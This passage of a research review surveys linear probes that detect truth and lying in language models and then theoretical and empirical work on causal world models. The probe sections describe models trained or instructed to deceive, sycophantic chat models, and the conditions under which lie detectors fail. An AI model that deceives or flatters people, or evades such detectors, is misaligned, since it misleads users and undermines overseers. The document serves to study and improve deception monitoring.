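Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds together, and it did well on each, including both kinds of lie. They infer that the model has general truth directions, which probes trained on a single kind can miss. They hypothesise that the model's activations contain directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work for all kinds to ones that work for only one.

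However, a probe that works on every dataset may not reflect a single general category. Suppose one unit is 1 for true factual statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for everything else, while a second unit is 1 for honest answers, −1 for sycophantic ones and 0 for everything else. A probe trained on the factual statements learns the direction (1, 0) and gives every answer in the sycophancy data a score of zero. A probe trained on both datasets learns (1, 1) and classifies everything correctly, although the model has two separate features rather than one general feature. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be sums of specific ones.

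They found both general and specific directions. They trained a probe on all kinds, removed its direction from the vectors, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions, which were at right angles to each other, all worked well across the kinds. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a test about concealed insider trading. After they removed the shared directions, new probes trained on one kind still classified that kind well but were near chance on most others, which confirms that specific directions exist. The evidence for a single general feature is weaker, because a model with several separate features for each kind would also allow several different sums of those features.

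In another test, the researchers erased the directions that predict one kind of truth and retrained probes on the other kinds. The new probes still worked on the kind they were trained on, but they now transferred to some kinds and failed on others. Partly overlapping groups of kinds therefore seem to share directions.

Ying and colleagues then shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model along the directions they had found while it answered 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised the log probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the questions were all factual, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophancy.

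Chat training appears to change this geometry. Before chat training, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all except ethics) detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. After it, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. In two Qwen models, the change appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more heavily. They suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than their base models. But chat training changes both behaviour and geometry, so the comparison doesn't show that one causes the other.

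### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

A model may still represent the truth when the AUROC is far below 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains how, using a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the task prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
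| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every example. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. It resembles a Waterbirds training set in which every background matches the bird, and the labels can't determine which of the two properties the probe has learned. With rivals, the two properties are always opposite, so every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for one it ranks wrongly for the other:

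AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

An AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained several models on the game by rewarding the prescribed answers, and instructed others to deceive rivals. On every trial, the prompt also assigned two random letters to the values 0 and 1, and the model answered with a letter, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting which letter the model was about to produce. The table compares final-layer truth probes trained on ally trials with those trained on both ally and rival trials. All were tested on new rival trials.

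| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on ally trials | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to all rivals | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to all rivals | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

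The last column shows that a linear probe could still recover the secret bit in every case. The probe could not have reconstructed the bit from the prescribed answer and the speaker's role alone, because the bit equals the answer for allies and the opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and role follows that pattern.

The mixed training set was also about twice as large (700 trials instead of about 350), and Jayabahu did not compare sets of equal size. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the additional data, although more ally trials would not have separated the two labels.

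The last two rows show that aliasing allows a reversal but does not guarantee one. These models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probes trained on allies mostly ranked the truth correctly. Jayabahu tested whether the rate of false answers or the model's confidence predicted which probes would reverse, and neither did across models.

The difference doesn't show up on ally trials either. Jayabahu tested an instructed Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of the system prompt, in a simpler version of the game without letters. For each variant, he trained a new probe on ally trials and also applied a fixed probe from a reference prompt. In one variant, both probes classified all new ally trials correctly, but on rival trials the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. Across the variants, the new probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 and the fixed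 one from 0.875 to 1.000. Someone who retrained the probe for each prompt might conclude that the model's representation of truth changes drastically between prompts, when much of the difference comes from the probe.

The experiment's main weakness is that the prompt states the bit, so the probes may detect a copy of the input rather than something the model worked out. In a further version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers according to a rule. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. That delay suggests that the probe detected the result of a computation. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so Jayabahu could not reproduce the near-total reversal. The results also concern only one game with single-letter answers,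 and decoding the bit doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Instructions, writing styles and personas

Researchers often train lie detectors on pairs of prompts, one asking for honest answers and one for deceptive answers, so the instruction to lie and the lie itself mostly occur together. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes this way on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and found AUROCs of at least 0.998. But in 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction. In the two sizes where Kumar checked, the probes scored these correct answers about as high as the false ones. The probes may therefore have learned the category "told to deceive" rather than "false".

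Kumar's probes also failed when the model wrote in unusual styles, falling to chance in the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters. Kumar then added four styles to the training data (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) and tested the probes on four others, such as slang and sarcasm. The average AUROC was 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the largest. The activations had already contained a usable signal, and training on more varied text let the probes separate it from style.

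Varying the style did not address the differences between kinds of deception. Without the added styles, a probe trained on instructed lies about facts had an AUROC of only 0.147 in the largest model on answers that contradicted the model's own belief. Kumar also rejects the idea that deception is a single direction, partly because the direction in which the activations vary most gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. That argument is weak, since every linear probe scores inputs along a single direction and Kumar's reached 0.998. The probes' failures to transfer between datasets are better evidence that no direction learned from a single dataset works for all of them.

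In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on only three numbers per input, which leaves fewer accidental patterns for a probe to learn. They asked a small Llama model to play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and averaged its activations for each role. They then found the three directions along which these averages differed most and used each input's position along them to train the probes. Transfer improved for most pairs of deception datasets, although some probes became less accurate on the dataset they were trained on. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them.

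### Lies and honest denials in the same words

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on larger models. They added roles that falsely deny knowing something, along with honest counterparts, then subtracted the average activation for honest roles from the average for deceptive roles. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the resulting persona direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 on datasets other than the one used to fix its sign and scale. Ordinary probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the others. The persona direction also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but did worse on a Qwen model (0.453 against 0.559).

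The persona direction's apparent ability to recognise lies in one dataset largely disappeared when the wording was held constant. The dataset contains answers to hazardous questions, and nearly all the lies are false claims not to know the answer. Al Zami and colleagues selected the replies that consisted of exactly "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The persona direction had an AUROC of 0.721, which was no better than the best random directions (up to 0.733). Random directions can score this high because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, which also differ in other ways.

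Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a second direction for knowledge. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denials after both. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

k = μ(denial of something known) − μ(denial of something unknowable)

This direction had an AUROC of 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral on the identical replies, above the random directions in both. It beat them narrowly in Qwen and failed in Gemma, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies. The direction may still partly reflect the kind of question, because a classifier using only the text could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. The result suggests that recognising a false denial requires information about what the model has learned, which a deceptive manner of speaking doesn't provide.

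### One category or several

The evidence suggests that language models represent the truth of plain factual statements as a fairly general category, at least in larger models. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, and these probes correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. Probes also transferred well between the five kinds of truth. Lying is a different category from falsehood, since it also depends on what the model knows and what others expect of it. There is no reason to expect a probe for false statements to detect a false "I do not know", which is a statement about the model itself.

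Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue for several specific categories of deception. They trained probes on the same factual statements, preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and tried many wordings of these instructions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of facts 2.5%. Across ten datasets, the mean AUROC was 0.689 with the standard instructions, 0.721 with the best single alternative, and 0.797 with the best instructions for each dataset. The last figure is too optimistic as a forecast, because they chose the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results, and the best of many probes will score well partly by luck. They report that experiments on synthetic data suggest a similar gain is possible when the kind of deception is known beforehand.

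A better test of generality is to train a probe on several kinds of lie and test it on another, because a sum of features specific to the training kinds would not help with a new one. When Al Zami and colleagues did this in Llama, probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth, compared with 0.732 after training on a single dataset. Leaving out the dataset of false denials raised the average to 0.915. Different kinds of lie therefore have something in common that probes can learn from varied examples, though it covers false denials of knowledge less well. But more variety did not always help. Al Zami and colleagues' persona direction did worse when built from ten families of role-play questions than from the best single family (0.881 against 0.911).

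How well a detector works also depends on what caused the lying. *Did You Lie?* reports that detectors based on activations did better in more capable models when a prompt made the models lie, but their performance dropped sharply on models that had learned to lie during training. A probe that works across many topics and prompts can therefore still fail when the model itself changes.

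## Causal structure, in theory and in tests

A classifier that relies on signs of which X-ray machine took an image, or on the background behind a bird, can fail when the machine or background changes. A network that represented what causes what could, in principle, predict which associations will survive the change. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that any system able to cope with enough changes must have learned causal knowledge of this kind. In experiments on real data, however, restricting a predictor to causal features has often brought little benefit.

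### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. Suppose an infection causes fever. In a clinic, 10% of patients have the infection, and fever occurs in 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients. Then 17% of all patients have a fever, and 47% of those are infected.

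A model with the arrow reversed can reproduce the same figures. In that model, 17% of patients have a fever, and the infection follows in 47% of those with a fever and 2.4% of those without. No number of patient records from this clinic could distinguish the two models.

An intervention can distinguish the two models because it sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. If doctors give every patient a drug that removes fever, written do(fever = no), the first model predicts that 10% are still infected, while the reversed model predicts 2.4%.

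Many distribution shifts are interventions in this sense. Suppose an epidemic raises the share of infected patients from 10% to 50%:

| | Before | During the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients who have a fever | 80% | 80% |
| Patients with a fever who are infected | 47% | 89% |

*Model-Augmented Estimation of Conditional Mutual Information for Feature Selection* (2019) states that a predictor that uses only direct causes of the label carries over to a domain where those causes have a different distribution, as long as the mechanism that produces the label stays the same. A predictor that also uses effects of the label may not carry over. For example, suppose infection becomes more common but causes fever at the same rate as before. An old estimate of how likely an infected person is to have a fever still holds, but an old estimate of how likely a person with a fever is to be infected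 does not.

Image labelling arguably predicts a cause from its effects, because the dog in front of the camera produces the pixels. But if a label records what an annotator decided after looking at the photograph, the photograph causes the label. On the first view, an image classifier that could use only causes would have no input, since every pixel is an effect. The shadow of fluid in the lung is also an effect, in this case of pneumonia, yet it remains useful at other hospitals.

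### The theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. A classifier is such an agent, with the label as its decision and the negative loss as its utility. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the others. Such a rule might fix the variable's value, add a constant to it or flip it from yes to no. The theorem also covers mixtures, which apply one intervention with some probability and another otherwise. It makes four main assumptions:

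- The agent's decision doesn't influence the variables that determine its utility. Classification meets this condition, but most control tasks, such as driving, do not.
- The best policy depends on the distribution of the variables. Otherwise the agent would never need to adapt.
- The variables include every common cause of any two of them, although the agent need not observe them all.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. An agent that copes with unknown shifts needs at least as much knowledge, so the conclusion applies to it too.

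If the agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all tasks its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence its utility. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters, for example when one variable changes only the spread of another and the utility depends only on that second variable's average. If the agent's regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

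The proof shows how to infer the model from the decisions. Suppose a program decides, without examining patients, whether to treat them. Its utility is 1 if it treats an infected patient or leaves an uninfected one untreated, and 0 otherwise. A researcher who sees only the program's decisions wants to know whether exposure to a carrier causes infection.

1. The researcher considers a shift that exposes every patient. Suppose 80% then become infected, a figure the researcher doesn't know. The program treats, since the expected utility is 0.8 with treatment and 0.2 without.
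2. The researcher picks a second shift for which the other decision is certainly better. For example, every patient is exposed but a vaccine prevents all infections. Not treating is now better by 1.
3. The researcher mixes the two shifts, with probability q for the first. The advantage of treating is then 0.6q − (1 − q).
4. The researcher varies q and records where the decision switches, which is at q = 0.625. With an unknown infection rate p, the switch comes where (2p − 1)q = 1 − q, so p = 1/(2q) = 0.8.
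5. The researcher repeats the procedure with a shift that exposes nobody. If the infection rate is different, exposure causes infection.

In larger graphs, the proof starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works back through their causes.

The example also shows why regret makes the model less precise. A program that can fall short of the best utility by up to 0.1 may switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, which puts the infection rate between 0.73 and 0.89. If 75% of unexposed patients also became infected, the researcher might not detect any effect of exposure. The approximate model can therefore lack weak causal links.

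Richens and Everitt conclude that a classifier in ordinary training must learn whether the label causes the features or the reverse if it is to cope with all such shifts. As with the clinic's records, labelled examples from a single source can't determine the causal direction without further assumptions. Unlabelled data from the new domain can help. For example, an epidemic that raises the number of infections also raises the number of fevers, which would not happen if fever caused the infection.

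### New goals in the same environment

The 2024 theorem covers one decision task under many shifts. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P. The agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other.

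A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most δ, meaning that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that an algorithm can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability from the agent's choices alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

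For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps and at most 0.07 if it can handle goals of 101 steps. Even with a failure rate of 50%, the error at 101 steps is at most 0.10, so the agent must still have a fairly accurate model.

This proof also uses switches between two options. For example, a robot about to push a stiff door 100 times could choose to aim for the door opening at most k times or more than k times. A competent robot chooses the more likely outcome, so the k at which its choice changes shows how likely a push is to open the door.

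The result doesn't hold for goals the agent must achieve with its next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all such goals while its choices reveal nothing about the size of any individual probability. They also tested recovery in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered probabilities was low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

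An agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to new goals. Suppose two features of the state always change in the same time step. The agent can plan using the probabilities of their joint values, but it can't tell from these which feature causes the other. It would need to know this only if something outside the environment changed one of them.

The 2025 proof covers only fully observed environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the argument to partially observed ones, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) pursues similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

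### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems concern a model that can be inferred from an agent's decisions, and neither describes the agent's activations. A table that listed the best decision for every possible shift would contain the same information, so it would count as having learned the causal model. The theorems therefore don't locate the model in any layer or direction of a network. Richens and colleagues add that their result doesn't show that an agent uses its model, for instance to plan. Failing to find causal variables with a linear probe wouldn't refute the theorems, since the network could encode the information in a form the probe can't detect.

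The theorems also do not show that any actual network meets their conditions. The 2024 theorem requires low regret under every mixture of changes to every relevant variable, whereas an image classifier that stays accurate in fog and snow has handled two changes. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to imply some causal knowledge, but less than the full causal model.

The 2024 theorem implies that an agent without an accurate causal model must do badly under some shift, but it doesn't establish which shift or whether that shift will ever occur.

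### Invariant risk minimisation

In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a way to train networks to use causal features, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It needs training data from several environments, such as several hospitals. Let Φ be the part of the network that computes the representation, w the classifier on top of it, and R_e the average loss in environment e. IRM then tries to

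minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over all environments e,

subject to: for every e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss R_e than w

Without the second line, this is ordinary training on the combined data. The second line requires a representation for which a single classifier is the best in every environment. A representation that contains all direct causes of the label and nothing else meets this requirement, because the probability of the label given its causes stays the same unless something interferes with the label itself.

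The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues added a penalty to the loss in each environment:

λ · (rate at which R_e changes when all the network's scores are multiplied by a factor slightly above 1)²

If the penalty is zero in every environment, no environment would benefit from making the network slightly more or less confident.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on classifying coloured handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9). The digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment, because a quarter of the labels were flipped. Its colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses colour alone is therefore right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. IRM requires the same classifier to be optimal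 in every training environment. Colour violates this constraint because the best confidence to place in it is 0.9 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, while for shape it is 0.75 in both. Ordinary training reached about 17% accuracy in the test environment, and IRM about 67%.

Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2021 why this success may not carry over to harder problems. In a simple linear setting, they proved that IRM is guaranteed to discard the spurious features only if there are more training environments than dimensions of spurious features. With too few environments, IRM can rely on spurious features. Suppose, for example, that the digits also have a background that agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, the reverse of the colour's rates, and that the two cues are wrong independently of each other. The network could then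 represent only whether both cues point to "low", both point to "high", or they disagree.

| | Both cues right | Both wrong | Cues disagree | Accuracy, guessing when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 72% | 2% | 26% | 85% |
| Second training environment | 72% | 2% | 26% | 85% |
| Test, each cue right 10% of the time | 1% | 81% | 18% | 10% |

This representation meets the constraint, since the same classifier is the best in both training environments. It is also more accurate there than shape, so IRM's objective favours it over shape. A third environment in which both cues agreed with the label 90% of the time would expose the problem, but real data have many more possible spurious features than environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that a non-linear network can have a penalty close to zero and still behave like an ordinarily trained one on data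 far from the training environments.

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz (2021) compared IRM and other methods in a benchmark called DomainBed. In one of its datasets, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. When every method had the same network design and the same amount of tuning, none clearly beat ordinary training. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports the same for most methods, including IRM, on Wilds, a benchmark of shifts from real applications. The paper's own causally motivated method did better than ordinary training on almost all the datasets.

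### Causal features in tables of data

IRM has to discover the causal features, but in a table with named columns such as "age" or "years of schooling", a person can select them. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt (2024) did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another.

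For each task, the study compared models trained on all columns with models trained only on columns that influence the outcome, or on a wider set that arguably do. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on all columns were more accurate in both the training domain and the new one. They also lost no more accuracy between domains than the causal models did. Methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than standard models trained on the causal columns.

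One objection is that Nastl and Hardt may have put some columns in the wrong group, but their results held when they varied the selection. A more serious objection is that tables rarely contain every cause. *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023) argues that a model built on direct causes is more robust than one built on all associated features, but the argument requires the model to include all the direct causes. Suppose a table used to predict income has a column for education but none for the state of the local economy. Education is a cause of income, but its relation to income differs between a booming region and a depressed one. A column for rent, which is partly an effect of income, could improve the predictions in both.

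Although the experiment is therefore a poor test of the theory, it does fairly test the advice people draw from it. According to *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), some researchers recommend selecting predictors by their causal role so that medical models work in new settings. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that selecting from the available variables in this way can reduce accuracy without improving stability.

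Some evidence does favour causal models. In an example in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a non-causal model had a lower error than a causally constrained one on familiar data but a higher error when the correlations between the features changed. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) analysed the survival of seriously ill patients and found that a model with all predictors did not hold equally across patients with different numbers of other illnesses. However, an unstable model can still be more accurate than a stable one in every group.

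### A transformer that predicts orbits

Planetary motion allows a cleaner test because the causal mechanism is known. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained them by a force between the sun and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

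Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network generalises as if it had learned Newton's mechanics. In their inductive bias probe, they train the network further on many small artificial tasks and examine how it extrapolates, whereas a linear probe leaves the network unchanged. In each of 100 tasks, the correct output was a simple function of the planet's state, such as its relative position and velocity. A network that had organised orbits by state should give related answers for similar states across the tasks. This network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

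In a more direct test, the researchers trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, using 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system. It predicted the remaining forces poorly, although a simple nearest-neighbour method with access to the true states predicted them well. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

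We should not take the individual formulas literally, since symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers. But the same search recovered Newton's law from a model trained on the true states, so the problem lay in the network's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network uses separate rules of thumb for different data. They got much the same result when they simplified the data to pairs of bodies with similar masses.

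Richens and Everitt cite earlier work in which a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Changing that representation changed the network's predictions accordingly. Vafa and colleagues trained a network further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The boards it produced often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. Predicting legal moves does not require distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves.

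### The reply to the orbit experiment

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to how positions were fed to the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones until training brought their vectors together. In the trained network, a linear probe on these vectors accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Without accurate positions, the network can't calculate a distance, let alone a force. Later layers may still have recovered the positions in a non-linear form, as the accurate orbit predictions suggest.

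Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training, so that small errors did not build up. They then varied how many past positions the transformers could use. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear probe accounted for.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
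|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With a long history, the network represented the ellipse, as Kepler did, and with two positions it represented the force. For a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + (Δt)² · (force / mass)

A network given only two positions is almost forced to calculate the last term. This restriction builds part of Newton's answer into the design, though it doesn't specify the force law.

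The reply also does not address part of the original finding. Liu and colleagues gave the sun the same mass in every simulation, so their networks did not have to learn how force depends on mass. They also looked for the force with linear probes, which can find information that the network would not use in a new task. Vafa and colleagues used a harder test, which measured how the network adapts to new tasks.

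### How large the shifts are

The theorem and the experiments cover shifts of very different sizes. In the coloured-digit example, a classifier that uses colour is 85% accurate in training, and one that uses shape is 75% accurate. If colour agrees with the label in 80% of new cases, the colour classifier is still better. It falls behind only when agreement drops below 75%, and at 10% it is behind by 65 points. The 2024 theorem requires an agent to do well at every level of agreement, including complete reversal. Nastl and Hardt compared existing domains, in which most associations probably weaken without reversing.

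Their finding is therefore compatible with the theorem, and it resembles the linear trend that Miller and colleagues found, in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data also do better after a shift. A causal method should then be most useful in the domain that differs most from the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its causally motivated method was only competitive with its rivals on average but beat them all in the worst domain. The size of the shifts doesn't explain why Nastl and Hardt's causal models lost as much accuracy as the others, and missing causes are a more likely reason.

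In the orbit experiments, every planet moved along an undisturbed ellipse, for which Kepler's description predicts as well as Newton's. Networks given a long history of positions even made smaller errors than those given only two. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs the mechanism to cope with situations far outside its training data, but they did not test this. A sudden push to the planet, a local intervention on its velocity, could test it. A network that uses the force could calculate the new orbit from two positions recorded after the push, but one that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one.
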